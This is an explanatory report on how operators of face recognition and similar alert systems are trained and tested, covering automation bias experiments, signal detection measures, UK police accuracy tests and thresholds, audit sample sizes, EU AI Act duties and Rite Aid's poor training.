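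Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. Each count is part of a larger one, so the base rate is already included and the reader only has to add and divide. The percentages have different denominators, and combining them takes Bayes' theorem. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that people solved 4% of such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as natural frequencies.

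Most people still fail with counts if nobody teaches them the method, partly because many convert the counts back into probabilities and get confused. A trainer should make trainees write the counts down and keep using them.

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) used computer tutorials to teach some people to express a problem in counts and others to put probabilities into Bayes' formula. Both groups could apply what they learned to new problems, but the group taught counts improved more at first and retained more over the following weeks.

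A comparison with 113 students supports the finding on retention. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught them to use either Bayes's formula, a two-by-two table, a grid of cases or a frequency tree. All four groups did equally well immediately afterwards, but the formula group solved fewer problems four weeks later, a difference that a test at the end of a course would have missed.

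The method also works beyond simple alarms. Medical students who practised on problems with one test and two possible diagnoses later solved 40% of harder problems in which the test had three possible results, and 81% of harder problems with two tests. An operator who has to combine a face match with a time card faces a two-test problem.

All of this evidence comes from written problems that supply every number. There seems to be no experiment in which guards or police reviewers learned to use natural frequencies and then handled real alerts. The skill would probably prevent some mistakes, such as reading a false positive rate of 0.0003% as the chance that an alert is wrong. An operator who has it can also judge how much checking a typical alert needs. But a guard who knows that 60 of 63 gun alerts are false still has to work out which three are real.

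### Practising with failures

A trainer can warn operators that the system makes mistakes or let them experience some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Their participants, 23 engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also open readings such as tank levels and flow rates to check the system themselves.

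All the students first learned to find and repair faults without the aid. The researchers then warned them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the rest. The researchers told this second group afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid correctly handled the first nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those whose training had included faults the aid missed. These percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The students trained on misses also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

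The two groups did about equally well when the aid missed another fault, because by then the warned group had also experienced a miss and learned from it what the warning hadn't taught them. If police operators first experience such a failure on the job, someone might spend a night in a cell because of it.

The aid detected the fourteenth fault but misdiagnosed it. About 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, in nearly equal numbers in both groups. They trusted the diagnosis even though they had just seen the aid miss two faults. Practice with misses had taught them to watch for faults when the aid reported none, but not to check its diagnoses.

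An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. According to Bahner and colleagues, the results mirrored theirs:

| Failure met in training | More checking while the aid is silent | More checking of its diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | Yes | No |
| Wrong diagnoses | No | Yes |

These were small experiments with students, and testing people on a single misdiagnosis can't rule out a modest difference between the groups. But Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) found a similar result in *Experience of automation failures in training*. They trained 45 people with an aid that was reliable, prone to misses or prone to misdiagnoses, and tested them a week later. People who had trained with misses relied very heavily on the aid when it misdiagnosed a fault. The differences in trust from training disappeared during the test, so even the right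 kind of practice may need repeating.

In recognition systems, a missed fault corresponds to a false negative and a wrong diagnosis to a false positive. Reviewers who practise only on false matches would presumably learn to check matches but might still treat the absence of an alert as proof that someone isn't on the watchlist. Practice on lookalikes might not even help an investigator notice that a suspect's profile picture shows somebody else, though nobody has tested that.

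Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people's later trust and checking more than long runs of good advice did. A short exercise with a few well-chosen failures could therefore be more useful than a long one in which the system is nearly always right.

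*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the whole field that Manzey co-wrote, concludes more pessimistically that both novices and experts show automation bias and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. His own experiments don't contradict this, because practice reduced one type of error but not another. In the spacecraft test, about a fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so teaching them to check more wouldn't have helped.

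### Cadets and the general public

Broader education about AI might reduce over-reliance even without practice on a particular system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All participants were of similar age and had attended university. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its responsible use.

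Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, participants could see every feature they needed to check the advice.

When the AI's advice was wrong, the public followed it in an estimated 18.2% of cases and the cadets in 8.3%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and accuracy in five practice rounds.

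The comparison doesn't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to attend. The academy selects its students, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The adjustment should remove part of this effect, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

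The cadets also changed their answers less often whatever the advice, which could mean that they were better judges of advice or just more stubborn. Telling which requires knowing how often they accepted good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI at nearly the same rate, 44.4% of the analysed rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

Those two figures probably don't measure rejection, because a person who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which each group received AI advice. If it had included only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, it should have covered about half as many. The researchers could settle this by leaving out the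 rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant.

The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public hardly distinguished the two. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible in general, but it couldn't improve accuracy here because the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often.

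### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Critics of bias warnings make the same point about courses. Telling people that a system is unreliable may simply make them reject more of everything, including its correct answers. Sensitivity and criterion separate the two outcomes. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 correct alerts and 100 false ones before and after a course:

| | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts rejected | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
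|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80 | 70 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After a course that only creates suspicion | 60 | 87 | 1.38 | 0.44 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 85 | 85 | 2.07 | 0.00 |

The suspicious reviewer catches 17 more false alerts but is no better than before at telling false alerts from correct ones. On a test containing only false alerts, the course that makes reviewers more suspicious would score slightly higher than the one that improves their judgement. Any fair test of training therefore needs plenty of cases in which the system is right.

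Suspicion can be useful when most alerts are false. If 900 of a detector's 1,000 alerts are false, the suspicious reviewer rejects 153 more false alerts than before and 20 more real ones. That could be worthwhile for detecting unattended luggage. In London, where about six alerts in 1,000 are known to be false, the same change in criterion would catch one more false alert and reject about 200 more correct ones. These figures would hold only if everyday alerts were as hard to judge as those in the test, which they usually aren't, but suspicion would still help more where more alerts are false.

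The evidence on warnings partly supports the critics. Li, Yang and colleagues warned participants about badly calibrated confidence scores, and those participants rejected good advice along with bad. A verbal warning may also work like the labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment, which shifted people's decision criterion without reliably changing their sensitivity.

Practice with failures seems to make people distrust the function that failed rather than the whole system. General distrust should have made the engineering students check everything more, but they checked only the function that had failed. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured how much they checked and doesn't report whether they also rejected correct diagnoses, so their sensitivity can't be calculated from it.

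### A worked exercise

The exercise below is for reviewers who check live face recognition alerts. It takes about half a day and draws on the experiments above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

In the counting exercise, the reviewer starts with the police force's own records. With figures like those from Western Australia, where nine of 292 alerts were false, about one alert in 32 is false. The trainer then asks what would happen at a site with the same number of passers-by but a third as many listed people. There would still be nine false alerts, but the correct ones would fall from 283 to about 94, so about one alert in 11 would be false. The reviewer writes out the counts each time.

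For practice, the reviewer judges 60 past alerts that the force knows to be correct or false, 30 of each. Of the false alerts, 15 show lookalikes or siblings, eight have a tiny or turned face, and seven have a poor or outdated gallery photograph. They include people from the groups in which the software makes the most false matches. After each answer, the trainer tells the reviewer whether the alert was correct, what probably caused any error, and which detail would have revealed it.

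In ten more cases, the system raises no alert, but an officer has some other reason to think a passer-by is wanted. In half of these, the person is on the watchlist with a bad photograph. The right response in all ten is to check the person's identity another way.

In the test, the reviewer then judges, without feedback, 100 new alerts (50 correct and 50 false) and ten new cases in which the system raised no alert. For each alert, the reviewer can open the original frame, the date of the gallery photograph and the text of the record, and the software logs which of these they open. In the spacecraft experiment, students who caught the misdiagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

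To pass, a reviewer must accept at least 40 of the 50 correct alerts, reject at least 40 of the 50 false ones, and avoid treating the lack of an alert as clearance in at least eight of the ten cases. Because both alert scores are required, nobody can pass by accepting or rejecting every alert. A reviewer who gets exactly 40 of each right has a d' of 1.68. Edakoth's untrained volunteers had a d' of 1.24 on the hardest false matches, so most of them would fail a test of similar difficulty.

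Chance has little effect on the result unless a reviewer's accuracy is close to 80%. A reviewer who gets 90% of each kind of alert right in the long run passes the alert part about 98% of the time, and one who gets 70% right passes less than 1% of the time. A reviewer at exactly 80% passes about a third of the time, so a force that considers 80% good enough should lower the pass mark or use a longer test.

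Reviewers who fail the test practise again alongside a strong colleague, then take another test with new faces. Everyone repeats the counting problem and a shorter set of alerts four weeks later.

| Part of the exercise | What experiments support | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Counts instead of formulas | Students retain the method better over four weeks | That operators will use it on real alerts |
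| Meeting failures in practice | It changes checking more than a warning does, in process control | That the effect carries over to faces |
| Both false matches and silence | Each type of failure teaches checking of that type only | The number of cases of each |
| Feedback and a strong partner | Working with a good matcher helps weak ones | That one session is enough |
| Logging what reviewers open | Less checking went with following wrong advice | Which items matter for a face alert |
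| Separate marks for correct and false alerts | Signal detection theory requires both | The 80% pass mark |

Training on an even mix of correct and false alerts is the riskiest choice. It gives reviewers enough false alerts to learn from, but they may return to work expecting half of all alerts to be wrong. The trainer should state the mix before each block and finish with the real proportion at the reviewer's own site. It's unclear whether that would be enough to correct how readily reviewers reject alerts, but hidden test cases during normal work could be used to check.

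A force that adopts the exercise should test it against a control group, as Towler and colleagues did with the courses they studied. It could train a random half of its reviewers first and compare their change in d' with the change among those still waiting. One reviewer's d' from 100 alerts is uncertain by nearly 0.6 in either direction, so an individual's improvement could easily be luck. With 30 reviewers in each half, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 0.2, if the exercise helps everyone equally.

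## How should accuracy be checked once a system is in use?

A supplier's accuracy figure applies only to the pictures, gallery and software version used to measure it. A police force uses the software with its own cameras, records and staff. Any of these can make the results worse, and no single test covers them all.

| Object of the test | Method | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Run stored pictures through the software | Cameras, crowds and staff |
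| Installed system | Send people with known identities past the real cameras | What staff do with the alerts |
| Operator | Show staff cases with known answers | Whether those cases resemble the system's own errors |
| System and operator together | Follow known cases from the camera to the final decision | Little, but it takes the most time |

Testing the software and the staff separately can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from some algorithms and 29% from another. Suppose algorithm A makes ten such errors in a million comparisons and reviewers accept 29% of them, while algorithm B makes 15 and reviewers accept 17%. After review, 2.9 of A's errors and about 2.6 of B's would remain, but a buyer who compared only the algorithms would choose A. The researchers recommend that buyers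 also consider how well people catch each algorithm's errors.

### What the testing standard covers

ISO/IEC 19795 is the main series of standards for testing biometric systems. It distinguishes three types of evaluation. Technology evaluations run stored samples through an algorithm, scenario evaluations use volunteers in a mock-up of the intended site, and operational evaluations measure a working system with its real users.

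Edakoth and colleagues point out that parts of the series cover attendants and other on-site staff, but none covers a person who reviews the algorithm's answers. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes forensic guidelines, defines the reviewer's role, but its guidelines treat the review as independent of the algorithm and concentrate on procedure. A police force can follow both sets of documents and still not know how many false matches its reviewers let through.

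### Testing the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a technology evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the software British police use to search the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned it.

The laboratory used photographs of the same 401 people who had walked past the cameras in its live tests. The photographs included custody-style portraits, phone pictures, snapshots and selfies, nearly all sharp and well framed. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images, split evenly among Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who weren't. For 28 pictures with odd results, staff used the software to mark the eyes by hand and searched again, so the test included a little human help.

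Without a threshold, the software ranked the right record first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows the results with a threshold. Its last five columns give the share of searches that returned a record even though the person searched for was not in the gallery.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
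| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, the rates for Asian women and men were 3.0% and 5.3%.

The false positive rate for Black women was roughly 100 times the rate for White women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and five times at 0.70. As the threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the two rates widened from 10 percentage points to 57. A police force that reported only the ratio could therefore make its system look fairer by lowering the threshold.

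In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. The laboratory reweighted its searches to match the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates. The real share of false candidates is probably lower, because Black women made up a sixth of the test gallery and presumably make up much less of the real database.

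The police haven't disclosed their threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software finds over 99% of true matches at the operational threshold. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, the operational threshold wrongly returned someone in at least 2.7% of searches overall and in about 10% of searches for Black women.

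The real database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly 105 times as many as the test gallery. If false positives grow as NIST's formula predicts, even the 0.2% false positive rate at threshold 0.85 would rise to about 19%. This is only a rough estimate, because the real gallery has a different mix of people and the search pictures are worse than in the test.

### The threshold that went up and came down again

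Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing potential matches fell from 56% to 14%, according to the council's documents. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision.

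Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month.

The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing results were false. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8% of true matches. If police pictures were that good, roughly nine-tenths or more of the missing results would have been false. But CCTV stills are usually much worse, so their true matches score lower, and the police probably lost many real leads.

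The council could have checked by having the software record the results from both settings for a month. Investigators could then have followed up a sample of the candidates that only the lower threshold produced. Neither account of the reversal mentions such a check. Pete Fussey, who had studied the Metropolitan Police's early live trials, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The forces' complaint also deserves an answer, since a missed match can leave an offender free, but a fall in the number of results is not enough evidence for it.

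The Home Office relies on human review to catch false matches, but the laboratory left that review out of its test. The results therefore can't show how many false candidates reviewers catch, or whether they catch as many when the candidates are Black women. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

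The regulator also learned of the findings late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy information commissioner, Emily Keaney, said her office had heard of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs had. She called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

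### The planned replacement

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test. The highest score between two different people was 3051 on Idemia's scale, and the lowest score for a true match was 3981. Any threshold between the two produced no errors for any group.

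Without a threshold, Idemia's product ranked the right record first in all 3,513 searches and Cognitec's did so in all but three, a difference that could easily be chance. With thresholds high enough to exclude every false positive, Idemia's still found every true match, while Cognitec's found 91.9% of them.

The gap between 3051 and 3981 may disappear in the real database. In the laboratory's figures, the false positive rate halves with roughly every 140 points added to the threshold. A gallery 105 times as large would need between six and seven halvings to make up for the extra images, which would push the strangers' top score to around 4,000 and roughly close the gap. Raising the threshold to compensate would miss few true matches with good photographs, because Idemia's algorithm still found 99% of them at a threshold of 6040. This test doesn't show how many it would miss with CCTV stills.

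Differences between groups do appear at other settings. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The laboratory didn't find the differences by ethnicity and sex statistically significant, but only 60 Black women took part, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the software found 90.2% of true matches for Black women and 95.3% for Black men, a statistically significant difference.

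According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results, officials will base the new settings on those results and other evidence, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. That monitoring matters more than the perfect score because it will involve real search pictures and reviewers.

### Logging alerts and outcomes

A useful log entry contains both pictures, the score, the threshold, the gallery size, the software version and the camera. It also records the reviewer's decision and how the person's identity was established. The reviewer should enter the decision before the identity check so that the result of the check can't influence it.

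Rejected alerts make accuracy hard to check. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts. Officers act on 80, find that 76 are correct, and dismiss the other 20 without stopping anyone. A log that covers only the 80 gives a precision of 95%, but the system's true precision is between 76% and 96%, depending on how many of the dismissed alerts were correct. Officers shouldn't stop people just to improve the statistics, so the log should count those 20 as unknown. In retrospective searches, which are less urgent, someone can check a random sample of rejected candidates against evidence unrelated to the face.

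British records fall well short of this. Big Brother Watch concludes from the inspectorate's report that forces aren't recording how they use retrospective searches, while Biometric Update describes the record-keeping as inconsistent. Some forces do better, and the inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's case management software. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, the ICO audited five forces and recommended comprehensive logging, image quality standards and regular accuracy checks. It made 107 recommendations across all topics, and the forces accepted 93 in full and the rest in part.

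Even a complete log can contain too few errors to compare accuracy between groups. Essex Police counted one false match in 383,000 scans. According to Biometric Update, the force still paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, and evaluations of the software followed.

### Planting known people

Logs don't record the people a system fails to recognise, so a force has to count these misses by testing the system on known people, as the laboratory did. It first used its 401 walkers to test the Metropolitan Police's NEC software, which detected 89% of them at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to a police statement that Sims quotes. Computer Weekly reports that with a watchlist of 10,000, about one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert.

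A police force can run a small accuracy test during an ordinary deployment. Suppose it adds photographs of 40 volunteers to the watchlist and has each of them walk past the camera once, without telling the officers who they are. The system flags 36 volunteers (90%), and officers accept 30 of those alerts, so the system and officers together identify 75% of the volunteers. With only 40 volunteers, the system's long-run detection rate could be from about 76% to 97%.

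Ten people walking past four times each would cost less but give less information, because the system tends to produce the same result each time for the same face. The volunteers should also walk past at dusk, in rain and wearing hats. Even so, these walks, like staged intrusions, will probably be easier to detect than real cases.

For retrospective searches, testers can use pictures from solved cases in which DNA or other evidence unrelated to the face identified the offender. They search once with the offender's record in the gallery, to measure how often the system and reviewer miss the right person, and once with it hidden, to measure how often the reviewer picks somebody else.

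### Testing again after a change

A software update can change both the accuracy and the scale of the scores, so an organisation should keep a fixed set of recordings with known answers and run it through the old and new versions before switching. The database's Cognitec software dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory's results for version 5.5 can't be applied to a newer version, which may be more or less accurate.

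If someone moves a camera, volunteers need to walk past it again to make new test recordings, because the old ones show the view from the previous position. If the gallery grows, testers can rerun the existing recordings against the larger gallery. After either change, the force should start a new count of correct and false alerts, because the old precision figure describes the system before the change.

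### False threats in X-ray screening

Airport screeners have the same problem as police reviewers who use accurate software. They hardly ever see a bomb, so their normal work can't measure how often they would miss one. Threat image projection therefore inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. The software shows a message that the threat was artificial if the screener reports it, or that they missed it if they clear the bag, and records the result.

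One shift gives a poor measure of a screener's accuracy. Someone who finds 20 of 25 projected threats has a hit rate of 80%, but their long-run rate could be anywhere from 59% to 93%. After 250 projections at the same rate, the range narrows to about 75% to 85%. The score also depends on which images the screener happens to get, since a gun seen from the side is much easier to find than a bomb behind a laptop. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results to get large samples and using a large library of representative threats.

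Projected threat images measure hits but not false alarms. A screener who stops a bag without one may have seen a real knife, so somebody has to search the bag and record what was in it.

Projecting threats also changes the behaviour it measures, sometimes for the better. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found the low-prevalence effect in laboratory searches of simulated luggage too, but short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep a better criterion for reporting targets during the rare-target periods that followed. This supports projecting threats even if nobody looks at the scores. However, a lower criterion also produces more false alarms, and every projection interrupts the queue. Screeners' scores can also rise without making passengers any safer if they learn to spot insertions by their odd edges or implausible positions, or memorise the pictures in a small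 library.

A face recognition unit could do the same with false matches. The software would occasionally put a pair of lookalikes in the reviewer's queue, record the answer and reveal the test before anyone acted on the match. The pairs should come from the system's own errors, because random strangers would be too easy to tell apart. In London, where fewer than one alert in 100 is known to be false, these tests could give a reviewer more practice in a month than real errors provide in years. There seems to be no published trial of the method with live alerts, and an officer beside a camera van may have no time for artificial ones. A force that tried it would have to exclude the planted cases from its precision figures.

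### How many checks are enough?

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the usual 95% level:

$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The approximation, three divided by the number of checks, works well once n is above about 30.

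| Checks | Errors found | Long-run error rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Up to 26% |
| 60 | 0 | Up to 5% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Up to 0.1% |
| 209 | 8 | About 2% to 7% |

The last row is the Western Australian police count after three months. An officer there could conclude that between one in 50 and one in 14 alerts were likely to be false. That range is enough to justify checking every alert, but it is too wide for comparing two sites.

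Sample size also limits what a test of a whole system can show. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a New Zealand trial in which 148 volunteers submitted live selfies. The department found that its system worked consistently for Māori and non-Māori users. Even if the system had not failed for any of the volunteers, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, or 4% for a group that made up half of them. A trial of this size could therefore miss a small difference between groups, though it can rule out a large one.

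All these limits are valid only if testers choose cases at random, the cases are independent and someone knows the right answer for each. If one badly chosen watchlist photograph caused five of eight false alerts, the sample contains less information than eight independent errors would provide, so the true range is wider.

### The 1% audit

Police forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1% of the records of their retrospective searches, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The article does not say what the auditors check, so it is unclear whether the audits reveal anything about accuracy. Audits of police databases typically check whether the user had a proper reason to search, which does not show whether the matches were right.

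Suppose the auditors do check the matches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) published the number of searches by several forces in 2023–24, which gives these limits:

| Force | Searches in a year | 1% sample | Error rate still possible if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 31,078 | 311 | 1% |
| Greater Manchester Police | 5,290 | 53 | 5.5% |
| South Wales Police | 1,727 | 17 | 16% |
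| A force with 1,000 searches | 1,000 | 10 | 26% |

Several forces made fewer than 1,000 searches in the year to March 2026, so their audit samples contain fewer than ten records. If 2% of matches at such a force were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong matches 82% of the time.

Each force should audit a fixed number of randomly chosen records rather than a percentage of its searches, because the precision of the result depends on the number of records checked and hardly at all on the share. Auditing 60 records in each of the 43 forces would take 2,580 checks, fewer than the about 3,000 that the 1% rule requires for over 300,000 searches a year. A force that found no errors in its sample could then rule out an error rate above 5%. Forces should also review every search that led to an arrest, since errors in those searches do the most harm, but keep these cases separate from the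 random sample.

Few forces meet even the current rule. According to figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council that LBC reports:

- two forces audited the correct number of records
- ten audited more than 1%
- seven had no auditor
- two had auditors who couldn't access the database
- 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one

These figures add up to 43, so each force presumably appears once. Only 12 forces are known to have done enough. An auditor without access to the database could check paperwork but could hardly compare the faces.

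The inspectorate blames weak and uneven oversight more generally. In HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, inspector Kathryn Stone calls for forces to be able to show that they manage the risk of bias and that people still make the decisions. Officials have until June 2027 to review the audit requirements. If the review only raised compliance with the 1% rule, small forces would still have samples too small to be useful.

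### Giving operators the results

Operators need the results for their own site, given as dated counts. A notice at the start of a shift might read: "Last 13 weeks at this site: 84 alerts, 80 correct, 3 false, 1 unknown. Software and cameras unchanged." An officer can see that one alert in 28 was false, or one in 21 if the unknown alert was also false.

A new site has too few alerts to estimate its false alert rate from local results alone, so the force can start from its overall record and give local results more influence as they accumulate. Suppose 3% of alerts across the force are false, and the force gives that record the weight of 100 alerts. If the new site's first ten alerts are all correct, its estimated rate is three false alerts in 110, or 2.7%. If three of the ten are false, the estimate is six in 110, or 5.5%. The weight is a matter of judgement, and should be lower if sites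 differ a lot.

The force should also decide in advance when a run of false alerts needs investigating. At a site where 3% of alerts are normally false, four or more false alerts in 30 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so a run like that is a good reason to check whether someone has moved the camera, updated the software or added a poor photograph to the watchlist. A force that monitors 80 sites should expect about one such run by chance in each round of 30 alerts per site, so it should investigate before it switches anything off.

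The notice should list misses separately, using results from the latest test with volunteers, for example "36 of 40 planted people detected in September." If the site hasn't run such a test, the entry should read "not measured" rather than zero.

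## What must operators be taught, and what are they taught?

An officer who reads that one alert in 28 at a site was false also needs to know to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. EU law will require organisations to assign this kind of judgement to trained people, but most of the rules don't apply until December 2027. In Britain and the United States, inspectors and lawyers describe officers who acted on a match without knowing they needed other evidence.

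### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Article 4 requires both to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI have "a sufficient level of AI literacy" for their role, the setting and the people the system will affect. This duty has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, so it applies to training a guard to use a fall detector as well as to training a facial examiner. It sets no syllabus, test or number of hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage such training, so employers should check the current wording before relying on the 2024 text.

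More specific duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Live watchlists and searches with CCTV stills fit that description, but a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches the passport doesn't.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for operators |
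|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, the foreseeable conditions that affect it, how to interpret the output and, where appropriate, how well the system performs on particular groups |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | A system whose overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system |
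| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitoring during use; logs kept for at least six months |

Article 13 would give operators most of a system's error profile, but it can't give them the system's precision, which depends on the site. The deployer has to calculate precision from its own alerts. Article 26 requires monitoring but doesn't explicitly require the deployer to count false alerts.

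The duty on automation bias is also modest, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. The students whom Bahner and colleagues warned about their aid's failures were presumably aware too, but most still missed the first failure.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities have until August 2030 to bring theirs into line. A police force with an older system may therefore have more time to comply than the postponed dates allow.

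### Confirmation by two people

Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The operator can be one of them. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so an officer beside a camera van may never have to follow it. The requirement does not cover behaviour or object detectors.

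Results from the untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues suggest roughly how much a second reviewer adds. A single volunteer accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and 67% of the true ones. If two such reviewers judged independently and both had to agree, they would accept about 4% of the false matches and 45% of the true ones. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of a true match, with a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of 3, but they would reject more than half of the system's true matches.

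Real pairs of reviewers will catch fewer false matches than that, because a good lookalike tends to fool both. The benefit probably shrinks further if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, since Howard and colleagues found that labels credited to another person swayed their volunteers. The software should hide the first answer until the second reviewer has recorded theirs.

Under Article 26, police who search with recorded images also may not use the system's output as the only basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. It's unclear whether agreement between two reviewers would count as something more than the output.

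### What Rite Aid taught its staff

The most detailed official account of poor operator training concerns Rite Aid, the American pharmacy chain whose low-quality gallery photographs caused many errors. The chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

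Rite Aid taught staff how to navigate the website and upload new photographs, according to the FTC's summary for other businesses. The training materials either left out false positives or dealt with them briefly, and Rite Aid didn't take reasonable steps to improve the materials when it had evidence of the problem. It later bought a system with a button for reporting a "bad match" and required employees to use the button, but didn't make sure they did.

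Employees who doubted an alert also had instructions to act on it. Most watchlist entries carried the order "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Managers told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", so the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people.

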